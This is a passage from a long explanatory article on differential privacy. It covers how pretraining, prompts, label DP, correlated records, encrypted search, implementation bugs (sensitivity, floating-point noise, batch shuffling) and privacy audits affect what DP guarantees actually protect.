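A hospital's scans may look nothing like pictures from the web. BASIC-L, a model that scored 85.7 percent on ImageNet without training on it, scored only 59.6 percent on PCam, a medical image test, which is slightly better than guessing. But later evidence favors public pretraining. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leonard Berrada and others, who pretrained models on general images and fine-tuned them with DP on chest X-rays, among other data. These models performed nearly as well as the best non-private ones. The study didn't include models trained on the X-rays alone, so we can't tell from it how much the pretraining contributed.

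Private text may already be in a model's pretraining data. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) looked for such overlap in datasets that researchers use to test private text generators, which produce artificial records that an organization can share in place of the real ones. About half of the training samples in HoC, a collection of texts from cancer research, were in the pretraining data of the open model OLMo-2. Researchers have to sign an agreement to use PSYTAR, a dataset of patients' posts about the side effects of drugs. Sun and colleagues still found about 9.5 percent of it in RedPajama, a public collection of web text that they used as a stand-in for the undisclosed pretraining data of Meta's Llama models.

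To measure how much this overlap matters, researchers built versions of HoC with a growing share of samples that were already in OLMo-2's training data. They had the model generate artificial text from each version and trained classifiers on that text. The classifiers' performance improved by up to 3.4 percent as the overlap grew, which is too small a gain for overlap alone to explain why public pretraining works so well.

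The effect on privacy is more serious. If a patient's post appears in both datasets, the guarantee covers only one copy. Cyffers argues that if private data also appears in the pretraining data, the calculation of ε has to include it. Few companies could do this, since most developers of large models don't publish their pretraining data.

### What leaks from models fine-tuned with DP

Pretraining can't break the guarantee for Anna's messages to the clinic, provided that those messages weren't in the pretraining data. But it may affect how much of the permitted leakage an attacker can exploit. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Pythia model with one billion parameters, chosen because its pretraining data is public. They then tried to infer which texts they had used for fine-tuning. In this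 table, 0.50 means guessing and 1.00 means a perfect attack:

| Fine-tuning data | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Different from it | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

New texts similar to the pretraining data leaked slightly more than texts taken from it. For book passages at ε = 8, the attack scored 0.76 on texts from the pretraining data and 0.77 on new texts from the same source. If this result holds up, removing duplicates won't be enough to prevent the leakage.

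But the scores of 0.61 and 0.64 in the last column are a reason for caution, because no attack can average above about 0.53 at ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ if the DP training is correct. They must come partly from something else, such as a difference between the two sets of texts or a mistake in the code. The same problem may have inflated the scores at ε = 8, and the gap between the two rows is small anyway. A simpler attack averaged only 0.55 on similar data and 0.51 on different data at ε = 8.

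The choice of fine-tuning method mattered more than the type of data. On the similar data at ε = 8, the main attack's average score ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on which model parameters Marek and colleagues trained. Two products with the same ε may therefore differ considerably in how well they resist a particular attack.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) tested whether an attacker could get a model to repeat a secret, which is harder than detecting that a text was in the training data. The researchers planted up to eight copies of each secret in the fine-tuning data of a smaller Pythia model and trained it at values of ε from 0.05 to 16. They found no measurable memorization and couldn't extract any of the secrets.

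They also showed that such a test can raise a false alarm. At ε = 4, guessing alone reproduced 32 percent of the easier secrets (those with less uncertainty than a choice among about 550 equally likely options) but none of the 39 harder ones. A correct answer to an easy question about Anna therefore doesn't prove that the model memorized her messages.

These results are reassuring about whether a model will leak Anna's exact words, but less so about whether it will reveal that she was a patient. They also cover only the fine-tuning data, so a model could pass all these tests and still print Peter W.'s phone number from its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues propose auditing pretraining and fine-tuning separately and together, and testing for leaks of pretraining data again after fine-tuning.

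### Prompts, retrieved documents and logs

When Anna asks the finished chatbot about a new symptom, the software may look up her medical file and add it to the prompt. Neither the question nor the file is training data, so the training guarantee doesn't apply to them. If the software retrieves another patient's file by mistake, the model can quote it word for word, however small ε was in training.

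A company can claim ε = 0 if it never trains on private data. Tramèr and colleagues mention a proposal to personalize language models this way, relying on the abilities they already have after pretraining. The claim fairly describes a user's privacy if the model runs on her own phone, but if she has to send her messages to a server, its operator can read them all.

Large models make this problem worse because they don't fit on a phone. Tramèr and colleagues describe a choice between a large model fine-tuned with DP, which runs on a server, and a small one fine-tuned without DP, which runs on each user's device. The large model protects the people whose data was used to train it, but its users have to upload their own data. With the small model, users can keep their data on their devices, but the people whose data was used for fine-tuning lose the protection of DP. In 2022, a language model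 designed for phones had about 25 million parameters, and the models in research on private fine-tuning were 100 to 10,000 times as large. Developers have since built much more capable small models, so the choice is no longer as stark.

DP methods for prompts exist, but they serve a different purpose. Suppose the clinic wants to show the model some old cases as examples of how to sort new patients by urgency. In one approach, the software divides the cases among many separate prompts, counts how many prompts give each answer and adds noise to the counts. This limits what the final answer reveals about any one case. Sun and colleagues note that, for longer texts, most such methods have to consult the private data again for each token, so the privacy loss keeps growing. None of these methods could keep Anna's test results out of an answer about them, because a useful answer has to depend on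 those results.

The clinic's logs may contain a user's questions, the files the software retrieved and the model's answers. This raw data is as exposed as the stored messages. If the clinic fine-tunes its next model on the logs with differential privacy, the guarantee limits what that model reveals about them, but the logs themselves remain readable.

Tramèr and colleagues criticize privacy research as too "model centric" because it concentrates on training a model once and largely ignores what data organizations collect, how long they keep it and how many models they train on it. When someone is deciding whether to tell a clinic's chatbot about an illness, how soon the clinic deletes its logs and who can read them may matter more than the model's ε.

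### Protecting only the label

A company can also leave part of each training record out of the guarantee. Many models learn to predict one value, the label, from other information about a person, the features. For example, an advertising company might predict whether someone will click on an ad (the label) from the pages they have visited (the features). Label DP uses the same formula as ordinary DP, but the neighboring datasets differ only in one person's label. The features are the same in both datasets, so the guarantee doesn't limit what the output reveals about the features.

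Cyffers lists the usual examples of what label differential privacy is meant for: predicting income from public demographic data, severe diseases from health-related features, and clicks from user data. The guarantee makes sense if the features really are public. For example, if a researcher links a public list of voters to a confidential survey, only the survey answers need protection.

Label DP makes much less sense when the features are browsing histories. Suppose the advertising company publishes every user's full history under their real name, and randomizes only the record of whether they clicked, using the two coins from the drug survey. This satisfies label DP with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The same release would not satisfy ordinary DP with any finite ε at any useful δ. A real company would publish a model instead of the histories, but label DP doesn't prevent that model from memorizing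 them.

Cyffers calls it "deeply misleading" to use label DP to report a small ε, and would worry less about a larger ε that covers the whole record. She also argues that if a model predicts the label accurately, the features must be sensitive, because they reveal the label. That is true, but an accurate model trained with ordinary DP can also predict the label from them, even for someone who was never in the data. The decisive objection is that the label ε doesn't cover most of the record. An advertising company with a label ε of 1 could accurately say that it limits what its model reveals about each recorded click but offers no such guarantee for the browsing history.

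## Harms that differential privacy does not prevent

Suppose the advertising company instead protected each user's whole record, including browsing history, with ε = 0.1. Its model might still predict quite well which ads Anna will click on, even if the company had never trained it on her data. Differential privacy limits only what others can learn about her because an algorithm used her data, so they can still learn about her from other people's data.

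### What an insurer learns about a smoker who never joined

The usual example is the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Suppose an insurer knows that Mr. S smokes, but nobody yet knows that smoking is dangerous. The insurer puts his risk of lung cancer at 1 percent, the same as anyone's. Researchers then follow 5,000 other smokers, find that 750 of them develop the disease, and publish that count with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The added noise is typically about 10 cases, so the published rate is close to 15 percent. The insurer now puts Mr. S's risk at 15 percent and raises his premium.

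The study raised the insurer's estimate of the odds that Mr. S will get cancer by a factor of 17, while ε = 0.1 allows a factor of only 1.1. Both figures can be correct because e^ε compares a study that includes a certain record with the same study without it, not the insurer's beliefs before and after the study. Mr. S has no record in the study, so he loses no privacy by this measure. If he had taken part, he would have changed the true rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, and his premium would still have gone up.

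The same condition applies to the earlier limits on an attacker's certainty. They start from what he would believe after seeing a result computed without Anna's data, and he may already know a lot about her at that point.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and seven colleagues defended this distinction in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), during the argument over the US census. They were responding to a working paper in which Kenny and others predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate with the Census Bureau's differentially private test data as with the 2010 data, and Kenny's group concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues replied that to call such a prediction a privacy violation is to "define science to be a privacy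 attack". The method, they argued, only combines how common a surname is in each ethnic group with the makeup of the neighborhood, so the prediction can change when a voter moves across the country, even though the voter's ethnicity does not.

The makeup of a neighborhood of 3,000 people hardly depends on any one of them, but the makeup of a block with three residents is practically a list of their answers. Differential privacy handles this difference well, because random noise that changes a count by two or three people hides the block's residents and barely affects the neighborhood's totals.

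The distinction may not much comfort the person a prediction is about. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, retells how the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. One father complained about the ads for baby products his family was getting, and later learned that his teenage daughter was pregnant. If Target had trained its algorithm with DP on other customers' purchases, the family would have received much the same ads.

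Solove also cites research in which Facebook likes were used to infer people's party affiliation correctly 85 percent of the time and their race 95 percent of the time. Such predictions combine a pattern learned from many people with a few facts about one person. Training with DP protects the people whose data was used to learn the pattern. Protecting Target's customer would have required limits on what the store recorded about her purchases, or on what it could do with the prediction.

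### Relatives, friends and other dependent records

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer, who later defended the Census Bureau's system, and Ashwin Machanavajjhala described a case that is harder to dismiss as science. Bob lives with nine relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. Somebody asks how many people at Bob's address are infected, and a differentially private algorithm adds noise of about 1/ε to the true count.

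The true answer is either 0 or 10. At ε = 1, the noise is typically about one person, so hardly anyone would mistake one answer for the other. Suppose an attacker considers both equally likely and guesses whichever is closer to the published number. He would be right this often:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's record is in the data | 99.7% | 69.7% |
| Bob's record is not in the data | 99.4% | 68.1% |
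| Most that ε allows if Bob's record is unrelated to the others | 73.1% | 52.5% |

(Without Bob, the true answer is 0 or 9.)

Kifer and Machanavajjhala would point to the gap between the first and last rows. An ε of 1 seemed to limit the attacker to 73.1 percent confidence about Bob's health, yet the attacker is almost certain. The extra certainty comes from Bob's relatives, whose records are nearly copies of his. By group privacy, the guarantee for ten people together has an ε of 10, which allows near certainty.

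Frank McSherry, who replied in a series of blog posts in 2016, would point to the first two rows. The attacker does almost as well if Bob stays out of the data, so the guess depends very little on Bob's record. McSherry distinguished a person's own secrets, which stay secret if they withhold their data, from secrets about them that others can infer even without that data. DP protects the first kind. He also objected to the claim that DP assumes independent records. He was right, because the inequality holds for every pair of neighboring datasets, whether or not their records are correlated.

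The two sides compare Bob's situation with different alternatives. McSherry's is a world where Bob exists but his data is missing. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that privacy should hide whether a person took part in the process that produced the data, and a person's participation can affect more than one record. For example, when Bob joins a social network, some of his friends may meet through him and connect with each other. If the company deletes his profile before computing its statistics, those connections remain as traces of him.

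McSherry's reply is weakest in this example. It makes sense to tell Mr. S that he could not have changed the result by staying out of the study, because other smokers' cancers have nothing to do with him. Telling Bob that the traces of his friendships belong to other people is less satisfying. Neither case breaks the guarantee, but a company is at fault if it tells Bob that nobody can learn whether he is ill.

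Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proved that no definition of privacy can avoid this problem unless it either assumes something about how people's data depend on each other or makes algorithms useless. Suppose an algorithm is useful enough that an analyst can usually tell from its output whether an outbreak was large or small. If Bob was the town's only possible source of infection, so that the outbreak was large exactly if he was ill, the same output reveals whether he was ill.

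Several researchers have made such assumptions. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a post by Mittal, Changchang Liu and Supriyo Chakraborty, introduces "dependent differential privacy". Under this definition, neighboring datasets differ in one record and in the others that change along with it, so designers add more noise where the dependence is stronger. Under a more general framework called Pufferfish, designers list the secrets they want to protect and the ways the data might have arisen.

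These alternatives require designers to know how the records depend on each other. If they account for Bob's family but forget the coworkers he infected, he gets less protection than they promised. Ordinary DP makes no assumption about what an attacker knows, and these alternatives give up part of that advantage. Desfontaines's thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, describes similar problems with definitions that assume an attacker knows only part of the data. Arguments that a large ε is safe because real attackers know little therefore need particular care when the data is about families or contacts.

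When measurements of physical activity over time all come from one person, the designers can make the whole person the privacy unit, and it no longer matters how closely one measurement resembles the last. A talk on Pufferfish, *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated data*, therefore overstates the problem when it says that DP "does not apply directly" to such data. The designers can also treat Bob's household as one unit, though this takes about ten times as much noise. But in the smoking study, the records of all smokers are informative about Mr. S, and noise large enough to hide that whole group would also hide the fact that smoking causes cancer.

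### When the goal is to predict the private fact

Cyffers argues that some tasks can't have a good trade-off between privacy and usefulness because their whole purpose is to learn the private information. She expects this especially when an organization wants to detect a certain category of people, target individuals or carry out surveillance. An advertising company, for example, wants to know what a particular user will click on, which the user may regard as private.

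Her main example is a model that predicts the best ad for each user, with label DP protecting the record of past clicks. An accurate model has to capture the signal that the company claims to protect, so the value of ε makes no difference, and using DP "boils down to privacy-washing". She also contrasts two uses of a private conversation. A model trained on it to predict the next word could perhaps do so without revealing anything about the speakers' health, but a model trained to predict whether the speakers have a mental illness is designed to reveal that information.

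Her argument is partly wrong under the definition. Suppose the company divides a million users into 100 groups of 10,000 by their browsing, and publishes the share of each group that clicked on an ad for antidepressants. It adds enough noise to protect each user's whole record at ε = 0.1. The share is 0.5 percent across all users, but 8 percent among people who read a lot about insomnia and loneliness. The noise typically moves that figure by about 0.2 percentage points, so the company can still target the group.

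If Anna belongs to the group, her own click changes the group's true rate by only 0.01 percentage points. An attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that she clicked, and who already knows about everyone else, can become at most 52.5 percent sure. So the company has both an accurate predictor and a strong guarantee, which Cyffers thought unlikely. Cyffers treats the pattern and the individual click as the same information, but DP is designed to separate them.

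But her argument does hold when the output has to depend on Anna's own data. Suppose the company has 1,000 ads and, knowing nothing about her, would show her each one with probability 0.1 percent. If the choice of ad had to satisfy DP with ε = 1 for her browsing history, the company could show her the most suitable ad with probability at most 0.27 percent. Nobody would pay for targeting that poor, so a company that sells personalized ads has to leave the final step, in which the model reads Anna's history and picks an ad, outside the guarantee.

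Whether this is privacy-washing depends on what the company tells its users. It could accurately say that its model reveals very little about whether any one person clicked. If it advertises "private ads", most people will probably think that the company isn't trying to work out whether they are depressed. Cyffers is right about the "private ads" claim, which would be just as misleading with an ε of 0.01.

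### Encrypted search

Differential privacy lets the public learn patterns from data, which is what statistical agencies want. Someone who stores encrypted records in the cloud usually wants to hide those patterns as well as the individual records, so differential privacy can be unsuitable there.

Suppose a clinic keeps encrypted patient records on a rented server and wants to retrieve everyone aged 40 to 49. The server's operator cannot decrypt the records but can see which ones each search touches. Techniques such as oblivious RAM hide this access pattern completely by making all searches look alike, but they use a lot of bandwidth. Designers have therefore proposed schemes that use less bandwidth but leak the access pattern in a differentially private way.

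Pöllman and Tang (2025), in *Differentially Private Access in Encrypted Search*, attacked two such schemes for range queries like the clinic's. One appeared at the algorithms conference SODA in 2019 and the other at the security conference CCS in 2022.

The CCS scheme appears to be OPε, which Roy Chowdhury, Ding and colleagues (2020) describe in *Strengthening Order Preserving Encryption with Differential Privacy*. Order-preserving encryption turns larger numbers into larger ciphertexts (encrypted values), so a server can sort the records and find those in a given range without decrypting them. Even the best version reveals the order, which can be enough to estimate the numbers. For example, an operator who knows the typical ages of a clinic's patients can infer that the ciphertext in the middle of the sorted list probably belongs to someone of about the median age.

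OPε adds noise before encrypting. The clinic divides the possible ages into intervals, such as decades, and the software assigns each patient to one at random, usually the right one or one close by. It then encrypts the interval with order-preserving encryption. When the clinic searches for patients in their forties, the server returns everyone assigned to that interval, and the clinic decrypts the records and discards those of patients who aren't in their forties. The search misses any patient in their forties whom the noise put in another interval.

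Ordinary local DP would have made a patient of 20 look almost the same as one of 70, and the search would have been useless. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore chose a weaker guarantee that fades with distance. For any two values x and x′ and any set T of outputs, their encoding M satisfies

P(M(x) ∈ T) ≤ e^(ε·|x − x′|) · P(M(x′) ∈ T)

The exponent is now ε times the difference between the two values. For an operator who considers two ages equally likely, this formula limits how certain the encoding can make him:

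| Difference in age | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 8 years | 69% | 99.97% |
| 20 years | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 50 years | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues promised that at ε = 0.1 no attack could distinguish two ages up to 8 years apart. But the formula alone would let a server's operator who started with even odds become 69 percent sure which of the two ages was correct. Their promise also covers only a "snapshot" attacker, who gets one copy of the encrypted database, whereas the operator can watch searches for years.

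They were open about the weaker definition. They considered a person's exact age more sensitive than whether that person is young or middle-aged, and they recommended OPε only where the main concern is to hide differences between similar values. They called it a "win-win" in that setting because it always protects at least as well as order-preserving encryption alone.

The accuracy results are for searches at ε = 1 on a column with about 18,000 possible values. In a dataset of about 732,000 records, these searches missed an average of 4 in every 10,000 correct records, and the extra records the server returned came to 0.3 percent of the dataset. At that setting, the probabilities for two values only 10 apart may differ by a factor of 22,000. The promise about ages relies on a different value of ε, so a customer could not assume that it holds together with the figure for missed records.

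The SODA scheme probably relies on differential obliviousness, which *Adore*, by Qin, Jayaram and colleagues, describes as DP applied to memory access patterns. Changing one record can change the probability of any sequence of memory accesses only by a limited factor. The designers give up some privacy to get a faster system than they would with oblivious RAM.

Pöllman and Tang used inference attacks on real-world datasets to recover both the searches and the data. According to *Sprinkle Differential Privacy on a Bit of Everything*, the talk about this work, the attacks approximately reconstructed the underlying datasets even though both schemes satisfied their versions of differential privacy. Pöllman and Tang concluded that differentially private access either doesn't protect searches and data strongly, or protects them only weakly and makes the system much slower or less accurate.

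In a hypothetical example, a clinic stores 10,000 encrypted records on a server, sorted by age. Of these, 4,200 belong to patients under 40 and 1,400 to patients in their forties. When the clinic searches for patients in their forties, the software also fetches a random number of extra records at each end of that range, about 100 on average. That is enough to hide whether a particular patient is 49 or 50.

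The operator sees the search read the records from about position 4,100 to 5,700. Using public statistics on patient ages, he works out that these positions fit people in their forties. He now knows roughly what the clinic searched for and roughly how old some 1,600 patients are. Since there are about 140 patients for each year of age, the extra records blur the boundaries by less than a year. After a few more searches for other age ranges, he has an approximate age for every record on the server.

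No single patient affected this result much. If one of them had been 30 instead of 45, the positions would have moved by one, which the noise hides. The operator learned everyone's approximate age from the order of the records and the makeup of the whole clinic, just as the insurer learned about Mr. S from other smokers. This would be a successful result with good privacy in a published health study, but for the clinic it means the encryption has largely failed to hide its patients' ages.

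Inference attacks can't weaken a DP guarantee because they are only post-processing, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had pointed out, but they can still succeed if the guarantee permits them. Researchers already knew this kind of failure from encrypted search schemes without DP. Boldyreva, Gui and Warinschi (2024) recount that designers usually prove a scheme leaks nothing beyond a permitted list, and that attackers have repeatedly used harmless-looking items on that list to recover searches and data.

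Repeated searches weaken privacy further. If the software adds fresh noise each time, every search adds to the total privacy loss. If it reuses the same noise for the same search, the operator can see when the clinic repeats a search.

DP may still be useful in such a system if it is used to protect less. *Accessing Data while Preserving Privacy* (2017) proposes a design that uses cryptography to hide which records a search touches, and DP only to obscure how many come back, by adding dummy or random records. The operator of the clinic's server would then learn that some search returned about 1,600 records, but not which ones. He might still guess what the clinic was looking for, but he could no longer attach an age to each record. Searches would be slower, which the designers of the two faster schemes had hoped to avoid.

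## Errors in proofs and code, and the tests that find them

The two encrypted-search schemes leaked a great deal even though they satisfied their versions of differential privacy. In other systems, the stated guarantee is false. A mistake in the proof that an algorithm satisfies the definition, or in the program that implements the algorithm, can leave a system with a much larger ε than its owner advertises, or with no finite ε at all. The owner may have acted in good faith, and the output usually looks normal.

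Researchers have documented such errors at several points between the proof and the finished program:

| Where the error entered | Stated ε | Actual ε |
|---|---|---|
| Proof (a system that rewrites text) | Any value | About 6 to 32 times the stated value |
| Sensitivity (software that adds up numbers) | Any value | More than 65,000 times the stated value in one example |
| Number format (software that generates noise) | 0.000001 | No finite value |
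| Sampling (software that trains models) | 1.96 | At least 10.99 |

### A proof that measured the wrong distance

ADePT, a system from researchers at Amazon Alexa, rewrites a user's request so that the new version doesn't give away the original. One neural network turns the request into a vector of n numbers. The program scales the vector down if its length exceeds a limit C and adds noise to each number. A second network then turns the result back into a sentence.

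The amount of noise has to match the sensitivity, which is the most that one unit of data can change the result before the program adds noise. For the type of noise in ADePT, the designers should have calculated sensitivity by adding up the sizes of the changes in all n numbers. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) showed that they had used the straight-line distance instead. If two numbers change by three and four, the changes add up to seven but the straight-line distance is only five, so ADePT added too little noise.

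Two lists of n numbers, each with Euclidean length C, can be at most 2C apart in a straight line, but the absolute differences between their entries can add up to 2C√n. The true ε is therefore √n times the stated one. ADePT did not report n, so Habernal assumed typical values between 32 and 1,024, which make ε about 6 to 32 times as large. At a stated ε of 1, the probabilities could then differ by a factor of almost 300 in the best case and almost 80 trillion in the worst.

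ADePT is differentially private only with a far larger ε than its designers stated. Habernal concludes that it is not differentially private, which is not strictly correct, but the difference hardly matters to the user. He expected a corrected version to perform worse because it would need much more noise, so the system's promising results were partly due to the error. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023), which presents a later system of the same kind, accepts his finding.

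### Sums that go wrong inside the computer

A correct proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail to hold in software. Most DP software sums values from a fixed range, then adds noise. If every value is between 0 and 100, one more person should change the sum by at most 100. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found that the change can be much larger on a real computer.

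Whole numbers in software can overflow. An 8-bit number goes up to 255 and then starts again at 0. If the sum is 255 and Anna's record adds 1, the result is 0. Her record has changed the sum by 255, but the software has added only enough noise to hide a change of 1. Software typically uses 32 or 64 bits, but large values can still make a sum overflow. In one example with 64-bit numbers and about 131,000 records, the true sensitivity was more than 65,000 times what the software assumed.

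Decimal numbers have a different problem, because computers keep only a limited number of digits. If a computer rounds to three significant digits and the sum so far is 1,000, adding 4 leaves it at 1,000 but adding 6 makes it 1,010, so changing one record from 4 to 6 changes the result by 10.

Even the order of the records can change a computed sum. Casacuberta and colleagues describe a list of about 16.8 million ones and 8.4 million twos. In a common 32-bit format, the total is 33.6 million if the ones come first but only 16.8 million if the twos do, because beyond 16.8 million the format is too coarse to represent an increase of one.

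Casacuberta and colleagues found that every library they studied, including those from Google, IBM and Meta, underestimated sensitivity. In one experiment, they tried to tell which of two neighboring datasets a supposedly private sum came from. At the stated ε of 0.5, nobody should be able to guess correctly more than about 62 percent of the time, but they guessed wrong in only 3 of 20,000 runs.

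Casacuberta and colleagues had built those datasets for the purpose, and real data would rarely look like them. But some query systems let analysts apply their own formula to each record, so an analyst could replace everyone else's values with suitable numbers and leave only Anna's yes-or-no answer in place. Organizations that publish a fixed set of statistics are less exposed. Casacuberta and colleagues told the libraries' maintainers 30 days before publishing, and all indicated they were working on the problem. Many of the fixes are small, such as refusing settings that could cause an overflow, or converting decimals to whole numbers before adding them.

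### Noise that gives away the answer

In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2012) found an error in the step where the software generates the noise. Suppose a hospital with either 411 or 412 diabetes patients adds noise that is always an even number. If it publishes 418, the true count must be 412. Making the noise larger wouldn't help if it were still always even.

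Real software contained a subtler version of this mistake. A computer can store only certain decimals, so its noise can take only certain values. Adding those values to 411 and to 412 gives two sets of possible results that only partly overlap. An attacker may be able to tell from the last few digits of the published number that only one of the two counts could have produced it.

A single answer released with an ε of one millionth should tell an attacker almost nothing, but Mironov calculated that it would rule out one of two neighboring datasets almost 40 percent of the time. All four general-purpose DP systems then available to the public were vulnerable. He attacked one, Frank McSherry's PINQ, and reconstructed a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries. By PINQ's own accounting, the attack used a total ε of less than one millionth.

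Mironov's remedy is to add the noise first, then round the sum to steps about as wide as the noise before publishing it. Rounding only the noise isn't safe, because if two possible true values differ by half a step, their noisy results never coincide, and anyone who sees a single answer can tell which of the two values produced it.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) extended the attack to bell-curve noise and to models trained with DP. They also showed that the time a program takes to generate noise can reveal how much it added. Developers were slow to fix their software. In a talk, Desfontaines (2023) reported that OpenDP was fixed, that IBM's library had a fix for only one type of noise, and that the maintainers of SmartNoise Core wouldn't fix it because they had abandoned the project.

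### Drawing batches one way and calculating ε for another

The usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example is independently included in each batch with a fixed probability. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into equal batches and use them one after another. This is faster with large datasets, and the software and chips for training work best when all batches have the same size. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD acknowledged the difference, and many developers have since treated it as harmless.

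*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difference in privacy between Poisson sampling and shuffling can be serious. For 10,000 training steps with little noise and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed order gives about 11.00, so shuffling added almost no privacy. With more noise, ε was 0.031 with Poisson sampling and 0.26 with shuffling, so a guarantee that is very strong under Poisson sampling can be merely good under shuffling.

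To see why, suppose every other person's example lowers some number in the model by 1, and Anna's raises it by 1. With batches of 100, the batch with Anna's example adds up to −98 and every other batch adds up to −100. The attacker knows what the other batches should add up to, so Anna's stands out unless the noise hides it. With Poisson sampling, the batches vary in size and total, and Anna's example might be in several of them or in none.

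Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, took 101 combinations of settings from two published works on private training. One research group had openly said that it shuffled the data but calculated ε for Poisson sampling. The other hadn't mentioned shuffling, but its code used a standard tool that shuffles. In two-thirds of the combinations, the leakage was substantially greater than the stated ε allows. For several of the datasets, these were the largest gaps:

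| Training data | Stated ε | ε with shuffling, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Conversations (Persona-Chat) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Photographs of places (Places-365) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

These figures come from a simplified version of training in which the attacker controls every record's contribution. That much control would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues also tested real networks against weaker attackers. For a small image classifier with a stated ε of 1, an attacker who could insert one contribution into each batch demonstrated an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An attacker who controlled just the target record never demonstrated an ε above the stated one in their tests.

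People whose data went into such models may therefore face little extra risk from ordinary attackers. But DP promises protection against the strongest attacker, and a developer who states ε = 3 when the true value is above 12 falsely overstates that protection.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, developed a practical way to use Poisson sampling on large datasets by spreading the work over many machines, but shuffling is still common. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) treats shuffling as the method practical programs use, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) says that many large-scale programs use it instead for efficiency.

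Researchers are still finding gaps of this kind. After adding noise to the sum of the gradients, most programs divide the result by the actual or expected batch size. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual proof does not cover this division. Suppose a program uses all its records at every step, and removing Anna's record leaves 1,000 instead of 1,001. Dividing by the smaller number leaves about 0.1 percent more noise in the result. Nobody could detect that difference in a single parameter, but an attacker with 10 million parameters can measure the noise level to within about 0.02 percent, which is precise enough to detect it.

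Wang and colleagues audited single training steps in four published methods, three of which rely on Meta's Opacus library. They measured more leakage than the usual proof allows, using small datasets, where one person affects the divisor most. A developer can avoid the problem by dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data, because this division is only post-processing.

### Looking for errors inside the program

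A developer with access to the code can search for many of these errors. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, built a tool that runs a program on a dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighboring dataset but forces those steps to return the recorded outputs. Any value that is supposed to depend only on those outputs should be the same in both runs. If one differs, private data has leaked into it.

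The tool also compares the inputs to each noise step in the two runs. If the program declares a sensitivity of 1 but the inputs differ by 5, the program adds too little noise. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries this way and found 13 violations. They say most violations in practice come from errors in the code around the noise step, such as a wrong sensitivity or faulty accounting, rather than from the noise step itself. A developer who builds something larger with a library whose noise generation is flawless can therefore still get a false ε.

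### How an audit works

In a privacy audit, testers usually treat the program as a sealed box and attack it:

1. The tester chooses a test record, or canary, that a model is likely to memorize, such as a picture with the wrong label.
2. The tester trains many models on the dataset with the canary and many on the same dataset without it.
3. For each model, the tester measures how well it fits the canary and guesses "with" if the fit is better than some threshold.
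4. The tester counts how often the guess was "with" among the models trained with the canary (the true positive rate, TPR) and among those trained without it (the false positive rate, FPR).

The definition of DP limits how far apart these two rates can be. It holds for every set of outputs, including the set of all models for which the tester guesses "with". Putting that set into the definition gives

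TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking the logarithm gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose the TPR is 0.40, the FPR is 0.01 and δ is negligible. Their ratio is 40, so ε must be at least ln 40, or about 3.7. If the developer stated an ε of 2, the claim seems false.

But the two rates are only estimates, and the tester may have been lucky. Suppose the tester trained 1,000 models of each kind and guessed "with" for 400 of the first and 10 of the second. A standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced these counts. At 95 percent confidence for both rates together, the true TPR is at least 0.369 and the true FPR is at most 0.0183. The lower bound on ε drops to ln(0.369/0.0183), or about 3.0, which still refutes a stated ε of 2 but not one of 3.5.

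The number of runs also limits how large an ε the audit can detect. If the tester guessed correctly for all 2,000 models, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.37 percent, and the lower bound on ε would be only 5.6. Even with a perfect attack, refuting a stated ε of 8 with this formula would take about 11,000 models of each kind.

The same reasoning applies to correct guesses of "without", and testers can use whichever bound is higher. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does this in an audit of user-level privacy. It tries five canaries for each attack and corrects for the multiple tries, keeping the overall chance of a false result at 5 percent. Without such a correction, a tester who tried enough canaries would eventually conclude, by chance, that a correct program violates its guarantee.

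### A published guarantee that failed

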